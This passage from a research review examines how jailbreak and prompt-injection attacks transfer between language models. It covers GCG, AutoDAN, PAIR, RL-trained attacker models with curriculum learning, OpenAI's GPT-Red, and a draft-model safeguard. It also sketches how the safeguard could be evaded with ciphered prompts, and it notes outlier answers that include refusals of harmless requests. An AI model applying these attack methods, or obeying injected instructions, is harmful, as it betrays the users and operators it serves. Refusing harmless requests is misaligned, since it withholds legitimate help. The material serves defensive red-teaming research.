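Older jailbreak experiments agree less about the direction of transfer. Zhou and colleagues found that prompts built on Llama 2 and Llama 3 were at most 5% less successful on Mistral and Vicuna than direct attacks on those models. Prompts transferred in the other direction were typically about 20% less successful than direct attacks. Comparing against direct attacks is fairer than comparing raw transfer rates because it partly accounts for how easy each target is to break. But these figures come from the phrase check, the more lenient of the two judges.

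Ball and colleagues' suffixes follow the same pattern. They transferred much better from Llama 3.2, which few suffixes could break, to Qwen 2.5 than from Qwen to Llama.

*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) reports a counterexample. It took prompts from attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is hard to break, and tried them on other models, including Vicuna-7B, which is easy to break. GCG prompts scored only 8 on Vicuna, while prompts from AutoDAN, which gradually modifies readable human-written prompts, scored 35. The paper suggests that models understand harmfulness differently because of their design, data and training.

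A simpler explanation is that many of the GCG prompts had never worked on Llama 2. Meade and colleagues found that GCG searches on the Llama 2 models often failed. A prompt that failed to break the strong model it targeted is not necessarily a strong prompt, so a fair test of the asymmetry should include only prompts that broke their target model.

Prompts from a weak source can also do well on some targets. *JailbreakRadar* tried prompts built on Vicuna against seven other models. AutoDAN's prompts succeeded 87% of the time on ChatGLM3 and 82% on PaLM 2, but only 34% on GPT-4 and about 30% on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Which targets were more vulnerable depended on the attack, since GPTFuzzer's prompts succeeded more often on GPT-4 (45%) than on PaLM 2 (36%).

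### How both views can be partly right

The asymmetry helps reconcile the two views of adversarial prompts. If a strong model's weaknesses are largely a subset of a weak model's, prompts that break the strong model will usually break the weak one, but prompts that break the weak model will mostly fail on the strong one because the weak model has many weaknesses of its own. Tests on the same models could therefore support either view, depending on which model the prompts came from.

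This doesn't explain how models of similar strength differ, and on that question the web-agent results support both views. Injections worked 192 times on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 171 times on GPT-OSS-120B, and 115 of them worked on both. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, about 52 would have worked on both. The two models therefore share many weaknesses, but about a third of the injections that worked on GPT-OSS-120B failed on Gemini, and about two-fifths of those that worked on Gemini failed on GPT-OSS-120B.

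Some of these failures may be due to chance, because Korgul and colleagues ran the full set only once. On a sample of 120 tasks, three runs differed by less than 3% in their overall success rate, but runs with similar overall rates can still differ in which injections succeed. McCauley and colleagues' results for GLM 5 and Grok 4.20 are further evidence that models of similar strength can have different weak points.

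### Small models as an early warning

If attacks on large models often work on small ones, a defender can try a suspicious prompt on a small model first. Cai and colleagues built a safeguard on this idea. Companies already use filters to block harmful requests, but a filter that checks only the prompt can miss a disguised one. A filter that also checks the reply catches more, but it has to wait for the large model to write it.

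The safeguard uses a tiny draft model, either OPT-125M or SmolLM-135M, to write 20 draft replies to the prompt. Llama Guard 2 then checks each reply together with the prompt. If it classifies more than 15% of the replies (at least four) as unsafe, the system refuses the request. Otherwise, the system passes the prompt to the large model. The quality of the drafts doesn't matter because users never see them.

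The safeguard can work even if the attack doesn't transfer reliably. If each draft reply has a 30% chance of being unsafe and the replies are independent, the chance of at least four unsafe replies is 89%. At a 1% chance per reply, which might be typical of an ordinary prompt, it is about 0.004%. The safeguard fails more often when transfer is weak. At a 10% chance per reply, it would trigger only 13% of the time.

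Cai and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks built on Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Phi-3-medium transfer to small models. The transfer rate depended strongly on the attack method. It reached 88% for GCG prompts, but for AutoDAN prompts it was mostly below 20% and never exceeded 53%.

The safeguard's results followed the same pattern. With OPT-125M as the draft model, it let through 57% fewer GCG attacks than Llama Guard reading only the prompt, but only 8% fewer AutoDAN attacks. Compared with Llama Guard reading the large model's reply, it reduced failures by 17% on average, but the standard deviation was 45 percentage points, so the advantage varied widely.

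The time saved was much larger. The safeguard rejected an attack in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while the filter that waited for a reply took up to 334 seconds with Qwen1.5, because the large model had to finish its answer first. The filter that read only the prompt took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. All three accepted about 98% of ordinary requests. These were general writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, so the test doesn't show how often the safeguard would block a harmless question about poisons or computer security.

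Cai and colleagues don't report how often the small draft models answer the harmful requests without a jailbreak, so some of the apparent transfer may just be how those models usually behave. This hardly matters for the safeguard, which should block a harmful request whether or not the attack affected the draft model. The system also counts the draft model's refusals as warnings, so it can catch some attacks that don't transfer.

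The main weakness is that an attacker who knows about the safeguard could look for prompts that work on the large model but produce harmless drafts from the small one. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, but they don't test this claim. Their argument applies mainly to searches that adjust individual tokens. An attacker could instead write a prompt that the small model can't understand, such as a request in a cipher. The drafts would then probably be harmless nonsense, and the safeguard would pass the prompt to a large model that can read it.

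## How an automated search can target one model's sensitivities, and whether the search itself transfers

When an adversarial prompt fails to transfer, an attacker with a program that writes such prompts can run the program again on the new model. Developers and researchers build these programs for red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults before someone else exploits them.

### Searching where one model departs from the others

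In principle, a search could generate many sets of conflicting instructions, measure how several models resolve each conflict, and focus on those that one model resolves differently from the rest.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated and measured conflicts between values, rather than between a system message and a user. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs, which sets doing the task as asked against sound business advice. The models also wrote versions in which the user already leans towards one value. The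 process produced over 410,000 scenarios, of which about 300,000 differed substantially from one another.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, a language model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement on a request x is

D(x) = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the twelve scores for the first and second value. The researchers treat 1.5 as the threshold for high disagreement. If six models score 1 on a value and the other six score 4, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

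This measure is better at finding conflicts that divide the models into groups than conflicts on which one model differs from the rest. If eleven models score 1 and the twelfth scores 6, the standard deviation is only about 1.4. When eleven models agree exactly, the twelfth has to differ from them by the full six points to reach the threshold.

A separate count of outliers is more useful for a search aimed at one model. Zhang and colleagues call an answer an outlier if its score differs by at least four points from those of at least nine other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers, for different reasons. Grok's examples include answers that most other models wouldn't give, such as telling a voter whom to choose, while Claude's include refusals of harmless requests. A model can therefore be an outlier because it is stricter than the others, which doesn't help an attacker.

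The researchers used disagreement to look for faults in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, not to attack models. All five OpenAI models appeared to break the document's rules in 5.1% of the scenarios on which they strongly disagreed, compared with 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios. Some of these cases arose because the rules contradicted one another, so high disagreement may point to an unclear rule rather than a weakness in any model. The scenarios include few truly dangerous requests because safety measures blocked many attempts to write them.

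The study therefore tests methods for generating conflicts and measuring disagreement. Using the results to steer an attack search is only a proposal, and a model that weighs two values unusually isn't necessarily easier to attack.

Some evidence suggests that a search can specialize without such a ranking. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. In an early experiment, the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defender models, then replayed the attacks it had found for one defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, and the researchers concluded that the attacker had learned to examine each defender and tailor its attacks. Attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

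The failures to transfer are only suggestive, though, because attacks that work on weak models often fail on stronger ones anyway.

### What feedback a search needs

Searches differ in the feedback they use to determine whether a change to a prompt has helped. GCG uses gradients, which are detailed but require the model's weights. Attackers with the weights can also use knowledge of the network's internals. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) used this knowledge to break defences that had looked strong in tests with GCG.

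If a model's interface reports probabilities, a program can search without the weights by making random changes to the prompt and keeping those that raise the probability of the desired reply. Many commercial products return only text. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, showed that a search can work with text alone, by asking the model to compare two inputs and using its answer to judge which is closer to the attacker's goal. When they asked an open Qwen model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100 instead, it nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, which was too coarse to guide a search. Larger models generally made better comparisons and were therefore easier to attack this way.

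They also compared attacks found by searching on the target itself with attacks transferred from other models, using 57 pictures that every target could identify correctly. The attack had to make the target deny that the pictured object was there, using changes too slight for a person to notice.

| Target | Search on the target | Transferred pictures | Transferred pictures, then search |
|---|---|---|---|
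| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Transfer alone was nearly enough against GPT-4o mini, but against Claude Opus 4, combining transfer with search had a higher success rate than the rates for each method alone added together. A transferred attack that fails can evidently still be a useful starting point for a search. Making a model misclassify a picture is easier than jailbreaking it, though, because any denial counted as a success.

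PAIR, one of the methods that produce readable prompts, uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each reply from the target. This requires only text from the target, and the second model can adapt the prompt to the content of a refusal, but its predictions of what will work may not match how the target behaves. PAIR also has to run a new search for each request.

A single success or failure is weak feedback, because the same prompt can work on one try and fail on the next. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) repeated each of 384 attacks 50 times to measure how reliably it worked. They then had a language model improve the attacker model's instructions by comparing pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates. This worked better than using pairs in which one attack had succeeded once and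 the other had failed once. GPT-4o served as attacker, target and judge, and the researchers left open whether the improvements would carry over to other targets.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself by rewarding it for prompts that succeed. Training takes a lot of compute, but the trained attacker can write prompts for new tasks without a new search. In earlier work of this kind, OpenAI used automatic rewards and tried to make the attacks more varied, since an attacker that finds one reliable trick tends to repeat it.

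### Why training fails when every attempt fails

An attacker model can't learn which prompts work if none of them do. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call this the cold-start problem. They used an existing reinforcement learning method, PISmith, which has the attacker write a group of K prompts for the same task and compares their results. Each prompt gets a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then adjusts the attacker according to each prompt's advantage:

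A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If one prompt in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each failure is about −0.4, so training favours the successful prompt. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is set to zero. The same happens if all eight succeed.

A group is informative only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If s is the chance that a single prompt succeeds on a given task, the probability of an informative group is

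Λ = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ]

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the prompts fail and that all succeed. If K is 8 and every task has the same s, about 0.8% of groups are informative when s is 0.001, about 57% when s is 0.1, and 99% when s is 0.5. The share then falls to about 8% when s is 0.99, because an attacker that nearly always succeeds has little left to learn from that target.

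PISmith already gives extra weight to rare successes and encourages the attacker to vary its prompts, but neither helps if the attacker never finds a prompt that works.

### Training against a sequence of targets

Yin and colleagues dealt with the problem by training the attacker on easier targets first, which is called curriculum learning. The attacker was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 prompt injection cases in which simulated agents do tasks on GitHub, in online shops and in daily life. They trained it only on the GitHub cases.

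The main targets were Luna and Terra, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that are less robust than the largest version, Sol. The table shows the share of test cases in which at least one of ten prompts succeeded.

| Models the attacker trained against, in order | Success on Luna | Success on Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model under test | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | not reported |
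| GPT-5-nano, Terra | not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

An attacker trained against a weak model can learn to exploit weaknesses that stronger models don't have. The attacker's first target was GPT-4o-mini, which it learned to break with prompts that openly contradicted the user's request. Stronger models are trained to reject such prompts. Training against GPT-5-nano led the attacker to a less confrontational approach that also sometimes worked on Luna.

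The attacker had to train on Luna before it could learn from training on Terra. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, it failed on Terra in all 1,800 attempts on the training cases. After further training on Luna, it succeeded on Terra in 1.9% of attempts, which was enough for training on Terra to work. Yin and colleagues point out that zero successes in 1,800 attempts doesn't prove that success was impossible. The true success rate could have been about one in 600, though informative groups would still be rare at that rate.

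The final attacker succeeded on Terra in 18.3% of single attempts. With ten attempts per test case, it succeeded at least once in 45% of cases. If every case had been equally easy and the attempts independent, that figure would have been about 87%. The successes were therefore concentrated in certain cases, and more attempts would probably help less than expected from the single-attempt rate.

The results give one figure per curriculum and don't show how much that figure would vary if training were repeated. The difference between 1.4% and 87.5% is probably too large to be chance, but smaller differences, such as the rise from 87.5% to 93.8% on Luna, are less certain.

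### Six models the attacker had never trained against

Yin and colleagues then tested the Terra-trained attacker on six other models without training it further. One was a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained with SecOPD, a defence against prompt injection. The last column of the table excludes the GitHub cases, which the attacker had trained on, and is calculated from the paper's separate figures for each part of the benchmark.

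| Target | One attempt | Any of ten attempts | Any of ten, without GitHub cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 31.8% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 30.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 20.0% |

Before training, the attacker never succeeded against five of these models and almost never succeeded against Muse Spark. A standard prewritten injection failed against five of them and succeeded 3.6% of the time against the Qwen model. A general tendency to follow any planted instruction therefore can't explain the results.

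Leaving out the GitHub cases lowers the success rate on GPT-6-Luna from 47% to 32% and on GLM from 22% to 12%. Some of the reported success therefore depended on familiar tasks, but the attacker still succeeded against every target on unfamiliar ones. On AgentDojo, a different benchmark, it succeeded against Terra within ten attempts in 29.9% of cases, compared with 45.0% on AgentDyn.

The attacker was less successful against Gemini, GLM and Muse Spark than against Terra. These models may have different weaknesses from OpenAI's, or they may be more robust in general. Direct transfer to GPT-5.6-Sol was also weak, with a success rate of 7.3% within ten attempts, even though Sol and Terra share a developer and model family.

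These measurements come from a recent preprint by the method's inventors. The tests used simulated environments and mostly targeted smaller versions such as Luna and the "flash" models, so the results may not apply to larger models or to products with additional safeguards. Some of the planted goals are also mild. For example, getting an agent to post a compliment on a software project doesn't show that it would send private data to a stranger.

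### Transferable prompts and transferable attackers

The transfer experiments in earlier sections mostly reused exact prompts. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the attacker wrote new prompts for each test case, so it could transfer to another model even if most of its individual prompts didn't.

The attacker didn't adapt to the new models, however. Its input included the user's task, the planted goal and where its text would appear, but not which model it was attacking, and it received no feedback from the six new targets. It must therefore have written the same kinds of prompts for all of them. Its success supports the view that models share weaknesses, since training on OpenAI's models produced a way of writing prompts that also worked on models from several other companies. The figures don't show whether the same prompts worked on each model, because an attack counted as a success if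 any of its ten prompts worked. Sending an identical set of prompts to every model would settle this.

Continued training gives some support to the rival view. Yin and colleagues trained the attacker further on Muse-Spark-1.2, which raised its rate of success within ten attempts on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. Muse Spark had many weaknesses that the attacker hadn't learned to exploit on OpenAI's models. The additional training also raised the rate on the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, from 22.0% to 73.9%, so those weaknesses weren't limited to one release.

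Some of this gain could simply come from more training. To check, researchers could give the attacker the same amount of extra training on an unrelated model and then test it on Muse Spark. They could also test the Muse-trained attacker on Terra. If its success rate there also rose, it would have learned something that applies to both models, whereas a drop would mean it had specialized in Muse Spark.

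Models may be vulnerable to the same approach in different words, so weaknesses could be shared even if exact wording doesn't transfer. Even if each model has its own weak points, that doesn't make models safe, because an attacker with access to a new model can train on it and find them.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red adapts to each target during an attack. It can try a prompt on a defender model, see what the defender does, and revise the prompt before submitting a final version. Wallace and colleagues found that successive revisions succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts.

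GPT-Red, the attacker, learned by self-play against defenders that were trained at the same time. In each round, the training program chooses a task, a defender and a goal for the attack, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. GPT-Red may alter only text that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email. It earns a reward if its final attack is valid and succeeds, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

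In earlier academic work on self-play, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that it made models substantially more robust than training on a fixed set of attacks. But self-play can be unstable. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that earlier researchers had trouble using GRPO, the group-comparison method on which PISmith is based, to train attacker and defender together, and they propose a modified version.

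OpenAI worked on a much larger scale, using about as much computing power as it does for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and worse against others. Whether an attacker transfers therefore depends on how it was trained, as Yin and colleagues also found.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the indirect prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, compared with 13% for people. The human figure seems to be an average over individual attacks. It is probably not the share of scenarios in which anyone broke GPT-5.1, since competitors broke even Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model, in 13 of 37. If so, the comparison is between attacks that GPT-Red refined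 against the target and human attempts of varying quality. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attacks in a simulation and then used them on the live system, where it changed a price, ordered a new item to sell below cost and cancelled another customer's order. Attacks developed in simulation can therefore work on a real product, though this simulation closely matched the agent.

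### Using the attacker to train defences

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and uses its attacks to train other models. It used an earlier automated red-teaming system in the same way. When that system found a new class of prompt injections against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI released a newly trained version of the agent with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In a test where GPT-Red could refine its prompt injections against each model, it succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. OpenAI also reports that the Sol version failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and that the training did not reduce general ability or make the model refuse more legitimate requests.

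Part of this improvement could be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack. To check, Wallace and colleagues kept some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of GPT-5.6's training, and reserved the stronger half of a set of attacks for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests, so the training generalized, but many attacks still worked. It also resisted all the human-written attacks from the indirect prompt-injection competition, except one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success.

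Yin and colleagues tested the models independently of OpenAI. Their small attacker succeeded on Sol in only 2.9% of single attempts, which is consistent with OpenAI's results, though the tests differ. But it succeeded in 69.6% of attempts on Luna and 18.3% on Terra. OpenAI's published figures don't establish that these two versions received the same robustness training as Sol, and their smaller size may also make them easier to attack. Strong robustness results for one version of GPT-5.6 are therefore a poor guide to the security of a product that uses another.
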